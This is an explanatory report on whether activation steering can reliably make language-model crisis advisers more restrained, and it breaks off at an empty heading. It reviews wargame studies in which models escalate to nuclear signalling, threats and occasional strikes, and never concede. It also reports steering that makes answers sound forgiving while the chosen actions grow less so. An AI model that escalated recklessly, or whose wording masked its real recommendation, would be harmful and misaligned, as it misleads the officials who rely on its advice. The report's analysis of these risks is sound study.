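# The reliability of activation steering for language models that advise in crises

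## What activation steering is and what makes a crisis different

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering numbers inside the model while it runs. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and to produce each token it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. Someone who steers the model adds another list of numbers, prepared beforehand, to those activations. This changes neither the wording of the user's request nor the model's parameters, which are the numbers it acquired in training. Researchers have used steering to make models bring up cats, flatter less, and refuse more or less often.

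Most research on activation steering concerns small models and everyday tasks. A crisis adviser is a language model whose assessments, options or recommendations reach a person deciding in a crisis. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* reports that a King's College study of simulated nuclear crises found nuclear signalling in 95% of games. A government that wanted calmer advice might therefore try to steer the model toward restraint by altering its activations. Whether it could rely on the result depends partly on how the method works and partly on how a crisis differs from the conditions in which people normally build and test steering methods.

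### What counts as a crisis

*The Crisis Approach* (Boin and 't Hart, 2007) defines a crisis as a situation in which a community perceives an urgent threat to its core values or life-sustaining functions and has to deal with it under uncertainty. For judging an adviser, it helps to describe a crisis by four features: there is little time, the information is incomplete, errors can be seriously harmful or irreversible, and the situation is unlike past ones.

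Lack of time matters mainly because it limits checking. A planner with two minutes probably can't ask a colleague to review a model's answer, as a planner with a day could. Missing information makes this worse, since even a careful checker has little to check against. Kuipers (2022), in *Crisis management in government*, describes the first reports in a crisis as often "unverified, unspecific, contradictory, and very incomplete". Irreversibility means that a success rate alone can't show whether an adviser is reliable enough. A writing assistant that fails on one request in a hundred is a nuisance, but if a crisis adviser with the same record fails on a request about a missile launch, its ninety-nine good answers don't make up for that failure.

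The fourth feature is novelty. LoBianco, writing for Harvard's Center for Public Leadership, describes the work of Arnold Howitt and Herman Leonard, who study crisis leadership at the university. They hold that most emergencies are routine and that novelty turns an emergency into a crisis. Fire services and hospitals can anticipate house fires, hurricanes and ordinary outbreaks from experience, so they train and stockpile for them. But a familiar hazard may arrive at a scale far beyond what responders had prepared for, as the Los Angeles fires did. A hazard may also have no precedent, like COVID-19, which health authorities at first mistook for a more familiar kind of outbreak, helping it spread. Or several emergencies may strike together, like the earthquake and tsunami that led to the Fukushima nuclear disaster in 2011. Ordinary responses can then be insufficient or even harmful.

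Novelty is also the feature of a crisis that affects steering most directly. People build a steering vector from examples collected in advance and test it on similar examples. A routine emergency may well resemble those examples, but a crisis, almost by definition, resembles them less. Distribution shift is the technical name for this difference between the inputs used to build and test a method and the inputs it receives in use.

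A crowded emergency department and a conversation with a suicidal person both count as crises here, although hospitals and helplines meet them every day and Howitt and Leonard might call them routine. Both fully meet the first three parts of the definition, and for steering, novelty is relative to the examples used to build the vector. A nurse may have heard a kind of disclosure many times even if nothing like it appears in a set of a few hundred example prompts.

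### Where a model's output enters the decision

A model can contribute an assessment of what is happening, a list of options, or a recommended action. The distinction matters because errors in the assessment carry forward into the options and the recommendation. Boin and 't Hart describe how operators in the Three Mile Island nuclear accident misread a warning signal and applied the response that would have been right for the problem they thought they had. This made things worse, so they applied it again.

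Defence has current examples at both the assessment stage and the options stage. A US military team built an agent that drafts spot reports for the White House task force on the football World Cup. The team's lead, Captain Ryan Hetrick, says each report now takes 90 seconds instead of about 20 minutes, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. Officials get more time to coordinate a response, but they also start from an account of the situation written by software.

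The Pentagon appears to be moving fastest on AI that generates options for commanders. Agent Network, launched in June 2026, scans intelligence and operational systems and produces options within seconds, while people still select the targets, according to War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff*. *The Machine Staff* also describes a trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system drew up courses of action in under a minute, 97% of them viable, while human planners took about 19 minutes and 48% of theirs were viable. It acknowledges that the comparison somewhat favors the AI, because the vendor had cleaned and translated the data beforehand and the trial lasted only two weeks. Clean data tends to be unavailable in a crisis. The Army is testing a similar tool, COA-GPT, which generates and compares courses of action and aims to cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but DVIDS's *Army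 data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* presents it as an experimental testbed in an exercise.

In practice the stages overlap. The Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI-based command-and-control software, lets users identify targets, weigh response options and track outcomes without leaving the system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026).

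Medicine has the same structure. A model in an emergency department could summarize a patient's notes, list possible diagnoses, or recommend whom to see next. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, gives an invented example of a recommendation going wrong. A patient tells a medical chatbot that they passed out for a few seconds that morning. The chatbot recommends the hospital, the patient replies that it is probably just stress, and the chatbot agrees. If the person writing is suicidal and no clinician is involved, the assessment, the options and the advice all arrive in one message, sent to the person least able to check it.

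Steering a model towards restraint is sensible for its recommendations but distorts its assessments. A commander who asks how many launchers have moved needs the number, whatever it implies. A vector that shifts the model's answers generally will affect assessments too, unless someone limits it to recommendations.

### The operation

Nearly all current language models consist of a stack of layers. At each token, the model holds a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer in turn computes a result from the list and adds it back in. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token. An activation is the list at one layer for one piece of text.

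Steering rests on the hypothesis that many concepts which people can name correspond to directions in the space of activations. Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, give truthfulness, refusal and sentiment as examples. If restraint has such a direction, then moving an activation along it should make the output more restrained. The move itself is an addition:

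new activation = old activation + strength × steering vector

Activation steering requires someone to choose a layer, a vector, and a strength, which is a single number. Together these make up the operating point. It has to be fixed before a crisis, because during one there will be no time to tune it to the case and no known correct answers to tune it against.

The most common way to get the vector is subtraction. Researchers run examples of the behaviour they want and the behaviour they don't want through the model, record the activations at the chosen layer, average each set, and subtract the unwanted average from the wanted one. For the chatbot that gave in about the fainting spell, Barez and colleagues pair statements like "I maintain my assessment despite pushback" with statements that express giving way. They take the activation at the last token of each statement, average the differences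 over all pairs, and add the resulting vector at every step while the model writes its answer.

A toy model with two numbers per activation shows the arithmetic. Say that restrained advice averages (1, 3) and escalatory advice averages (2, 1). Subtracting gives the steering vector (−1, 2). A new request produces the activation (1.5, 1.5), and steering it at strength 0.5 gives

(1.5, 1.5) + 0.5 × (−1, 2) = (1, 2.5)

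Suppose the rest of the toy model is a simple readout, (−0.5, 1), which multiplies the first number by −0.5 and the second by 1, then adds the results to get a score for restraint. Steering raises this score from 0.75 to 2.0. The chance of restrained advice then rises from about 68% to about 88%, using the standard formula for turning a score into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

The score rose by 1.25, and in this toy model it would rise by the same amount for every request, since the gain depends only on the strength, the vector and the readout. Even with this uniform gain, no single strength suits every request. A request that produces the activation (4, −1) starts from a score of −3, which means a 5% chance of restrained advice. The same steering raises its score to −1.75, or 15%, so the requests most likely to get escalatory advice still mostly get it. Raising the strength to 2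 would bring that request to 88%, but it would bring the milder one to 99.7%, which amounts to advising restraint whatever the facts are.

In a real model, the gain varies between inputs because the layers after the point of steering are not linear. Suppose a later layer in the toy model ignores any part of the second number above 2. With the vector and strength unchanged, a request at (1.5, 0.5) still gains 1.25, but the one at (1.5, 1.5) now gains only 0.75, and one at (1.5, 2.5) gains 0.25. A real model has dozens of layers that transform their inputs in nonlinear ways nobody has written down, so the only way to learn the gain on a given input is to run the model on it. The gain can also be negative. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) notes that steering with a positive average effect can have a negligible or counterproductive effect on individual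 inputs.

### Variants

The method above, which adds the average difference to the running list of numbers, is called contrastive activation addition. Braun studies it on one small model with 36 sets of two-choice questions. Most of the evidence on reliability concerns this method or a similar one.

Within this recipe, seemingly minor choices can greatly affect how well steering works. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, held the steering step fixed and varied only the text from which they took activations and the position at which they read them. They tested three open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) of seven to nine billion parameters, on targets such as mentioning coffee, writing in emoji or refusing a request. When they read the activation at the end of an instruction, just before the model would start to answer, steering succeeded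 on average 48% of the time. When they averaged activations over finished answers that showed the behaviour, success fell to 20%. For a crisis adviser, this would mean that a file of exemplary restrained memos, the material an agency is most likely to have on hand, may be a poor source for a vector. That extrapolates from tasks such as writing in emoji to advice on deterrence, and it could easily be wrong. Both percentages also come from the best layer and strength found for each condition, so an agency that uses one layer and strength, chosen before the crisis, should expect no better.

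Inference-time intervention makes finer-grained changes by steering individual attention heads, the components within each layer that carry information from one token to another. The method trains a simple classifier on the output of each head, picks the heads where the classifier best separates, say, true statements from false ones, and shifts only those heads' outputs. Other methods use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Researchers inspect which texts activate an entry (a "feature"), label it, and steer by adding its direction. They may find a direction for something nobody thought to collect contrasting examples of, but the label is a hypothesis about what the direction does.

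Conditional steering applies the vector only when a test on the activation comes out positive, for instance when the request calls for a recommendation and not for a count of launchers. This would partly address the problem of distorted assessments, and in the toy model it would allow a high strength for requests that score −3 and none for the rest. But the test is a second component that can fail, and if it misses an unfamiliar case, the adviser is left unsteered in the situation that people installed the steering for.

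### Prompting, fine-tuning and the question of access

The main alternatives to steering are prompting and fine-tuning. Prompting adds instructions or examples to the text the model processes. This also changes activations, but through the model's ordinary computation, which steering bypasses. Fine-tuning trains the model further, which changes its parameters and so affects every later request.

Steering sits between prompting and fine-tuning. As Braun and colleagues point out, it needs much less data than fine-tuning and leaves the parameters alone, so an operator can switch it off by setting the strength to zero, or use a different strength for different users. Operators can also combine it with the other methods. One disadvantage that seems under-discussed is that nobody can read a vector of four thousand numbers the way a duty officer can read a prompt and object to a sentence in it.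 The officer would have to take the vector's effect on trust or rely on tests.

Unlike prompting, steering also requires access to the model's internals while it runs, so a customer who can only send and receive text can't do it. The operator must either hold the parameters and run the model on machines it controls, or have the provider do the steering.

*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon runs commercial frontier models on both classified and unclassified systems. One official told Vincent that GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified AI platform, doesn't offer an API, so staff can type prompts but can't have a program send requests to a model. Unless the department's contracts give it control of the models' internals, OpenAI, Google or xAI would have to make or approve any decision to steer them.

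Steering would also make it harder for an agency to change models. According to the same report, by September 2026 the department had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic's models within months, and Maven had switched earlier. Under Secretary Emil Michael wants to use several models at once because the leading model changes so often. An agency can move a prompt to a new model in an afternoon, though the prompt may work differently there. A steering vector is a list of numbers that has meaning only inside the model it came from, and Barez and colleagues warn that a direction found for one model may not carry over to another. An agency that relied on steering would have to rebuild its vectors, choose new operating points and repeat its tests every time it changed models. It could avoid this by keeping one open-weight model, but that model might fall behind, which is the risk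 Michael describes.

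## How unsteered models behave in simulated crises

Anyone who steers a crisis adviser toward restraint assumes that without steering it would be too ready to escalate, that is, to recommend moving to a more forceful or more dangerous level of conflict. The evidence for this comes from simulations. Language models escalate both when they play national leaders who make the decisions and when they recommend a course of action to someone else, which is closer to what an adviser does. How often they escalate depends on the model, the country it represents and whether there is a deadline, and the same model often gives a different answer when asked again.

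### Models as leaders

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had one language model at a time play all eight fictional nations in a 14-day simulation. Each day, a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. A separate model then described the consequences. All five models tested escalated in some form, most of them even when the simulation began without a conflict, and the escalation came in sudden jumps that were hard to predict. The nations tended to build up arms against each other, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

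The models tested were from 2023 and included GPT-4 and Claude 2, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. But it still matters that the simulation gave each nation a written description of its history and goals, and that some nations had the goal of changing the world order.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested the newer models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games in pairs, as leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They chose from a ladder of 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a value that the models couldn't see. Announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration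 had a value of 125, a tactical nuclear strike on a military target 450, a nuclear threat against major cities 850, and all-out nuclear war 1,000.

This study is the source of the Computer Weekly headline about nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises. Payne reports that both sides went at least as far as nuclear signalling (the rung at 125) in 95% of games, and that at least one side reached the level of a tactical strike (450), also in 95% of games.

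Claude reached the level counted in the second figure, an action valued at 450 or more, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. These counts include the threats at 850 and 950, which involve no new strike, and they count games rather than decisions, so the figure is easy to misread as showing that the models nearly always use nuclear weapons. Out of about 650 moves in the tournament, the models chose an action at that level only 28 times before the last turn of a game. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action, and an accident rule that occasionally escalates nuclear-level actions raised it to all-out war.

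In 21 games, the models never made a concession, however badly they were losing, though eight of the 30 options involved giving something up. The mildest action they took was returning their forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7% of moves.

Payne's results on deadlines are probably the most worrying for anyone who wants to test an adviser in advance. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in one of its six appearances and lost all four games it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it reached that level in all eight appearances and won six. Someone who had tested it only without deadlines would have concluded that it needed no correction, or perhaps that it was too restrained. Each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the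 story. The comparison also rests on very few games. But lack of time is part of what makes a situation a crisis, so even weak evidence that it changes a model's behaviour this much deserves attention.

### Models as advisers

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tests what models recommend in 151 short scenarios written by two international-relations scholars. Of these, 76 concern escalation in a crisis, and 25 each concern arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and building nuclear weapons. The team then varied the countries and added sentences that raise the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 responses.

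In one escalation scenario, an enemy's conventional strikes have destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal. The model must recommend one of five options: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, the use of conventional force, a threat of nuclear force, or the use of nuclear force. The main measure is the nuclear-option rate, the share of answers that recommend threatening or using nuclear force. It ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu AI's GLM. Nearly all of these answers recommended a threat. Recommendations to use nuclear force made up less than 2% of each model's escalation answers, and none of Claude's.

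These rates look far milder than Payne's, but part of the difference is arithmetic. The benchmark counts answers, while Payne's percentages count games, which lasted about 16 turns on average. Suppose that a model picks a nuclear option 8% of the time, independently on each turn. The chance that it does so at least once in 16 turns is

1 − 0.92^16 ≈ 74%

and at a rate of 23% the chance is about 98%. So a model that seldom suggests a nuclear threat in answer to any one question may well suggest one at some point in a long crisis, if officials keep consulting it. The same sum doesn't account for the tactical strikes. At 2% a turn, only 28% of games would contain one. The strategic threats in Payne's count explain some of the remaining gap, and turns in a real game are not independent, but it looks as though something in his games pushed the models further than single questions do.

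A multiple-choice question also leaves out most of what a human adviser might say. Jensen and colleagues checked how much this mattered by rerunning a sample of prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option. Models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. They rarely proposed anything new, and mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy with a threat held in reserve. Two experts read the 40 alternatives the models offered across all four subjects. For 28 of them, at least one expert judged that the closest listed option was the one the same model usually chose. The fixed options therefore seem to distort the crisis results only modestly. The test differed more from a real crisis in that the models saw a few sentences, answered once, and had no official who might have questioned or ignored the answer.

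The benchmark can't show whether models are more forceful than people, because it includes no human answers. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) made that comparison by giving a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China to both language models and national-security experts. In later papers, Payne writes that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen and colleagues write only that model responses *can be* more aggressive, and add that the game had no nuclear options. Both papers report that the models' answers shifted with changes to the scenario. This is weak evidence that a language model would take a country closer to nuclear war than its human advisers would. Testing that would require giving experts and models the same nuclear scenarios, which Jensen and colleagues list as future work.

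### The same question asked again

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) used a slightly modified version of the same US–China wargame, but let the models write their recommendations to the president in their own words. They collected 20 answers to the same prompt from each of five models and measured how much the answers differed, repeating the exercise 20 times per model.

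Counting differences between free-form answers is harder than counting multiple-choice letters, because two memos can use different words for the same advice. Their score builds on an existing measure called BERTScore. A separate language model turns every token in both texts into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. The measure matches each token with the most similar token in the other text and combines these similarities into one figure, close to 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Inconsistency is one minus that figure, averaged over all 190 pairs that 20 answers make:

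inconsistency = average of (1 − similarity of answer *i* and answer *j*)

To find out what an inconsistency score means, Shrivastava and colleagues altered ordinary answers to general questions in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, and reordering words and sentences gave 0.17. Changing the meaning while keeping the form as close as possible gave 0.37. They treated scores above 0.25 as a sign that two texts differ at least somewhat in meaning. The scores for all five models indicated differences in meaning, and some pairs of recommendations had almost nothing in common.

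The score doesn't measure whether the difference matters. Two cautious memos that cover different topics would be inconsistent but harmless, while two long memos that disagree only on whether to fire could score as quite similar, since most of their words match. So the study shows that a president would get a different memo each time, but not that some memos would be calm and others reckless.

The benchmark can address that because its options fall into tiers. For escalation prompts, the table gives Jensen and colleagues' figures for how often all five runs gave the same answer and how often only some of the five runs chose a nuclear option.

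| Model | Open-weight | All five runs agree | Nuclear in some runs, not in others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | no | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | yes | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | no | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | no | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | yes | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | yes | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | yes | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | yes | 25% | 42% |
| All models | | 43% | 24% |

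The overall 43% is less bad than it sounds, because all five runs had to agree. A model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time would meet that standard on only 44% of prompts. The last column shows a more serious problem. On about a quarter of prompts, some runs gave a nuclear answer and others did not, so the advice an official received would depend on which run they saw. For DeepSeek, 78% of nuclear answers came from such prompts.

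The open-weight models, except ERNIE, are less consistent than the closed ones. An agency could steer open-weight models without the developer's help, so unsteered behavior seems to be least consistent in the models where steering is easiest to arrange. Five open-weight models are too few to support a firm conclusion, and a newer one might behave differently.

Some of the disagreement could come from the order of the options, which the researchers shuffled on every run. That effect appears small, since models picked each of the five positions between about 17% and 23% of the time, and would have picked each 20% of the time if order had no effect. Most of the disagreement probably comes from sampling. The model draws each token at random from its probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it draws the less likely ones. The benchmark used a temperature of 1. An operator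 could set it to 0, so that the model always takes the most likely token and gives nearly the same answer each time it gets the same prompt. But this would mostly hide how close the model had been to choosing another option. Shrivastava and colleagues found that, for most of the models they tested, rewording the prompt at temperature 0 without changing its meaning could alter the answers more than sampling did.

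Consistency does not indicate safety either. Gemini is the most consistent model in the table, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its escalation answers.

### Countries and framing

Jensen and colleagues wrote their scenarios without naming the countries, so they could put different states in the same situation. Averaged over the eight models, the nuclear-option rate was 31% when the model advised North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States, the lowest rate among the nine nuclear-armed states. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often for North Korea, while Claude chose them most often for France and Pakistan.

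Jensen and colleagues decline to call this a bias. Pakistan's actual posture is to threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, so an adviser that ignored this would give Pakistan odd advice. In the sample the experts read, a quarter of the answers written for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Models seem to draw on information about each state, and the benchmark cannot show whether that information is apt or a caricature.

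Adding pressure to the prompt had less effect than changing the country. One version added two sentences, one saying that the situation threatened the state's survival and the other that some officials favoured a strategic nuclear strike. This raised the nuclear-option rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points each for GPT and GLM, with no significant change for the other five models. A version that mentioned a tactical strike instead raised the rate significantly only for DeepSeek, by 5.4 points. The sentence about survival never appeared alone, so its effect can't be separated from that of the sentence about officials.

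Language may also matter. Jensen and colleagues used only English prompts, but they cite work by Touchent (2026) in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

### Where the escalation comes from

The results so far fit the idea that models are disposed to escalate, some more than others. League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear-weapons laboratory, doubt this idea in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* They ran a wargame in which AI players led two nuclear-armed nations with a border dispute. In the first version, the players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, League and Dawson gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The game went nuclear in the third version, when Red was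 given an explicit objective to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

They suggest that escalation may come from the goals a game sets rather than from the model that plays it. They contrast this with two other explanations. One, which they attribute to Payne, is that escalation comes from the models themselves. The other, from Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, is that it comes from the training text, which they argue has a lot about coercion and deterrence but too little about how to calm a crisis.

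League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, which they say is too few to decide between the explanations. In their games, unlike in Payne's, the players set their own goals, at least at first, and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. Either difference might explain why the games were calmer.

Still, details of the earlier studies give this suggestion some support. In Payne's game, the side that acts more forcefully gains territory, and a large enough lead in territory wins. In one scenario, the model is told that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction" and that success requires decisive nuclear action. A model that then launches a strike may simply be following its instructions. Rivera and colleagues also gave their nations goals, some of which conflicted. The benchmark assigns no goal beyond what the scenario implies, and the models tested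 on it almost never recommended nuclear use.

But the structure of the game can't be the whole explanation, because models behave differently within the same structure. In one of Payne's scenarios, about a leader whose allies are watching for weakness, Claude and Gemini escalated to a strategic nuclear threat and finished in 16 turns. GPT-5.2, playing against itself in the same scenario, went 40 turns without escalating past nuclear signalling. Even in the scenario that all but requires a first strike, Claude opened one game by returning its forces to their starting positions, on the grounds that its intelligence was uncertain. In the benchmark, where every model saw the same prompts, 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly in their escalation answers. Most plausibly, goals and rules limit how far a crisis can escalate, and the model determines how readily it gets that far. On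 this reading, it remains unproven that all language models share a general disposition to escalate.

The explanation based on training text is the hardest for outsiders to test because developers don't publish what they train on. League and Dawson report one relevant observation from a set of Napoleonic wargames, in which the AI playing France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. If models repeat historical decisions when a situation resembles a famous one, they are least useful in a crisis without precedent.

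League and Dawson propose an experiment to separate at least some of these causes. It would run one fixed version of one model through one scenario a few hundred times, varying whether the players set their own goals and whether they pick moves from a menu. The experiment would cost little compared with a military procurement, and an agency considering steering its adviser would benefit from running it first. If the objective in the brief causes most of the escalation, rewriting the brief is a more obvious remedy than steering.

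### A baseline and a target

Choosing an operating point requires knowing how far the unsteered model is from where it should be, and on current evidence that distance varies widely. In the toy model from the previous section, steering changes every score by the same amount. Suppose an agency steers just strongly enough to lower the nuclear-option rate for North Korea from 31% to 10%, the unsteered rate for the United States. The same steering would lower the American rate to about 2.7%. If the agency had tuned its steering on American scenarios alone, it might have seen little reason to steer at all. The problem is more severe for GPT-5.2 under a deadline.

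Noise makes the baseline harder to measure. A tester has to compare steered and unsteered runs to learn whether steering changed an answer. When a model switches between nuclear and non-nuclear options on 42% of prompts without any steering, a single comparison is almost useless. Doing more runs can solve this problem but takes more compute, and the tester still won't know what the right rate is.

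The sources offer no agreed standard for judging escalation. The benchmark deliberately has no correct answers, since experts can disagree starkly, and it makes no claim that a nuclear threat is more escalatory than a conventional attack. The dispute data used for its categories ranks a nuclear alert below a conventional attack, while the strategist Herman Kahn's ladder of escalation places conventional war below nuclear threats. Someone building a steering vector from pairs of restrained and escalatory answers would have to decide which ranking to follow, and that decision would affect the model's advice in every crisis where the vector was used.

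Restraint may not be a single quality. Gemini recommended no escalation more often than any other model, in 58% of crisis answers, yet it declined to cooperate on arms control 69% of the time. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it also declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. These results describe the models' answers, not their activations, so a steering vector might still work on both subjects. But an agency that tested its vector only on crisis scenarios would have no grounds to expect it to work on arms control.

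Even in a crisis, more restraint is not always better advice. GPT-5.2 lost its open-ended games in Payne's tournament partly because its opponents learned to expect restraint and escalated. The game's rules rewarded force, so restraint might not fail in a real confrontation, but the losses show why a defence ministry might refuse to accept "less escalation" as the target. It would want an adviser that recommends threats that would deter and advises against those that would provoke, and nobody has the labelled examples needed to build that vector.

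## The case for steering a crisis adviser through its activations

Proponents of steering argue that instructions are less dependable. An operator who writes "prefer restraint" into a prompt can't be sure that the model will give it enough weight against the rest of the text, which in a crisis may include alarming reports, an impatient official and perhaps a message planted by an adversary. Steering software adds the same vector to the model's activations at every token, whatever the text contains, and adds as much of it in the fiftieth answer as in the first. By contrast, an instruction's effect may fade during a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models strayed from a character assigned in their prompt after only a few turns, as the prompt lost influence.

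Steering is also easy to adjust or switch off. It takes far less computing power than fine-tuning, as Chia, Wong and Pan (2026) note in *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*. A new round of fine-tuning would probably take longer than a crisis allows.

Rotalabs, a vendor that develops tools for steering and monitoring models, makes the most forceful military case for steering. "Prompting is not a control mechanism. It's a suggestion," it writes. It argues that a unit cut off from its network could carry steering vectors as small files, that an operator could load a different vector if the rules of engagement changed mid-mission, and that investigators could check a log of active vectors to see which controls were on when a system informed a strike. It says steering adds a single-digit percentage to the computing required. It also reports that steering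 was more predictable than prompting on most of the traits it tested, which included risk tolerance and the point at which a system refers a decision to a human, but it provides no data.

The claims about size and speed are plausible, since a vector is only a few thousand numbers. The log would be less useful, because it would prove that a vector was active but not that the vector had its intended effect on the answer. The vendor's main objection to prompts is that compliance with the rules of engagement "can't be probabilistic", but this applies equally to steering, which shifts the probabilities of the next token. Rotalabs concedes that it has seen no rigorous evaluation against sophisticated attacks, and that no established framework exists for testing this kind of control.

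The case depends on whether, and how reliably, steering changes a model's decisions in the intended direction. No published study appears to have steered a model's activations inside a full crisis wargame like those run by Payne or by Rivera and colleagues. The closest experiments use much simpler games, short conflict scenarios and simulated conversations, all with open-weight models that are small by current standards.

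### Cooperation and hostility

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player who defects against a cooperator does best, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, Chojnacki (2025) tested three models with two to eight billion parameters. He gave each model all 64 possible histories of the first three rounds and measured how likely it was to defect in the fourth. He steered the models with features from sparse autoencoders, the dictionaries of directions described earlier.

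Without steering, LLaMA3-8B defected with an average probability of 70%. Adding a feature associated with good-faith and bad-faith dealing lowered this to 47%, and subtracting the feature raised it to 75%. The paper's headline reduction of 28 percentage points compares the two steered conditions, while the reduction from the unsteered model was 23 points. In Gemma-2B, a feature labelled "sacrifice" had a larger effect, lowering defection from about 55% to 22%.

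Chojnacki found these features through a broad search, which covered 2,339 features in Gemma-2B alone. He reports their effects on the same histories he used in the search, so the effects might well be smaller in another game. The features' labels also did not reliably predict their effects. Defection was 47% when he added a feature that responds to mentions of trust and 50% when he subtracted it, a small difference even though trust seems relevant here. Someone building a restraint vector would have to test its effect on decisions rather than rely on its label.

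In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built an altruism vector from everyday dilemmas rather than searching for one that worked in their games. A model answered 50 dilemmas, about matters such as charity and helping coworkers, under altruistic and then non-altruistic instructions. The researchers added the resulting vector at one layer of Qwen 2.5-7B while it played six games. In the Dictator Game, where the model decides how much of $100 to give to a player who has no say, the average gift rose from $15 without steering to $55 at a strength of 3. This is encouraging for proponents because a vector made from one kind of example changed decisions of a different kind. Steering a crisis adviser would depend on the same sort of transfer, but to decisions much less like the examples.

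Their forgiveness vector produced a more worrying result in a version of the Trust Game where the model decides how much money to send to a player who has betrayed it before. As Sun and Zhang raised the strength, a second model rated the answers as more forgiving, but the choices became less forgiving. The strongly steered model tended to send a cautious sum of around $30 and call it a measured step towards rebuilding confidence. At lower strengths, its answers had expressed sympathy for the other player and given more consideration to what it might gain by investing. The altruism vector had a similar but smaller effect in a game about making amends, where a strength of 5 tripled the ratings but raised the payments by only half.

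Steering could similarly fill a memo on a border clash with the language of de-escalation while the recommended deployment stayed the same or grew. An evaluation that scored only the memo's tone would count this as success, so a test of a crisis adviser needs to record the action it recommends.

Sun and Zhang also built vectors for the model's predictions about other players. These changed those predictions more than the original altruism and forgiveness vectors did, which suggests that the two kinds of vector are partly distinct. If so, an operator might be able to steer a model's recommendations towards restraint without making its assessments of an adversary much more optimistic. The evidence comes from only one small model, though.

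*Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi et al., 2025), a study mainly by psychologists, simulates a town of 25 language-model agents divided into two groups. To check what was happening inside the model, the researchers told it to respond with or without hostility to ordinary encounters between the groups, at work or in a café, and built a hostility vector from these cases. They then used the vector to steer the model on held-out scenarios. On a five-point scale, average hostility was 1.63 without steering, 4.44 when they steered towards hostility and 1.40 when they steered away from it.

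Steering therefore increased hostility more than ten times as much as it reduced it. Much of this difference is probably a floor effect, since a model that scores 1.63 on a scale starting at 1 has little hostility to remove. Sun and Zhang found a similar asymmetry. Steering away from altruism had weak and variable effects, perhaps because their model was already about as selfish without instructions as when told to be selfish. At strengths below −2, this steering even made the model offer more money in two of the games.

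An agency can't avoid this problem by relabelling the vector, because adding "restraint minus escalation" is the same operation as subtracting "escalation minus restraint". The result depends on how the model behaves before steering. In the benchmark of Jensen and colleagues, most answers avoided the nuclear options even without steering, so the agency would be trying to remove a minority of dangerous recommendations from a model that usually gives milder ones. This looks more like lowering hostility from 1.63 than raising a gift from $15, and the large effects in these experiments may not be a good guide to how well it would work.

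Abdurahman and colleagues also steered with vectors taken from statements that the other group threatened the agent's safety or traditions. This raised hostility, but much less than the hostility vector did. They suggest that such vectors may carry over some context from their source texts and partly overwrite the details of the current scenario. If so, a restraint vector built from texts about past crises could obscure the facts of a new one.

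### Emotion and escalation

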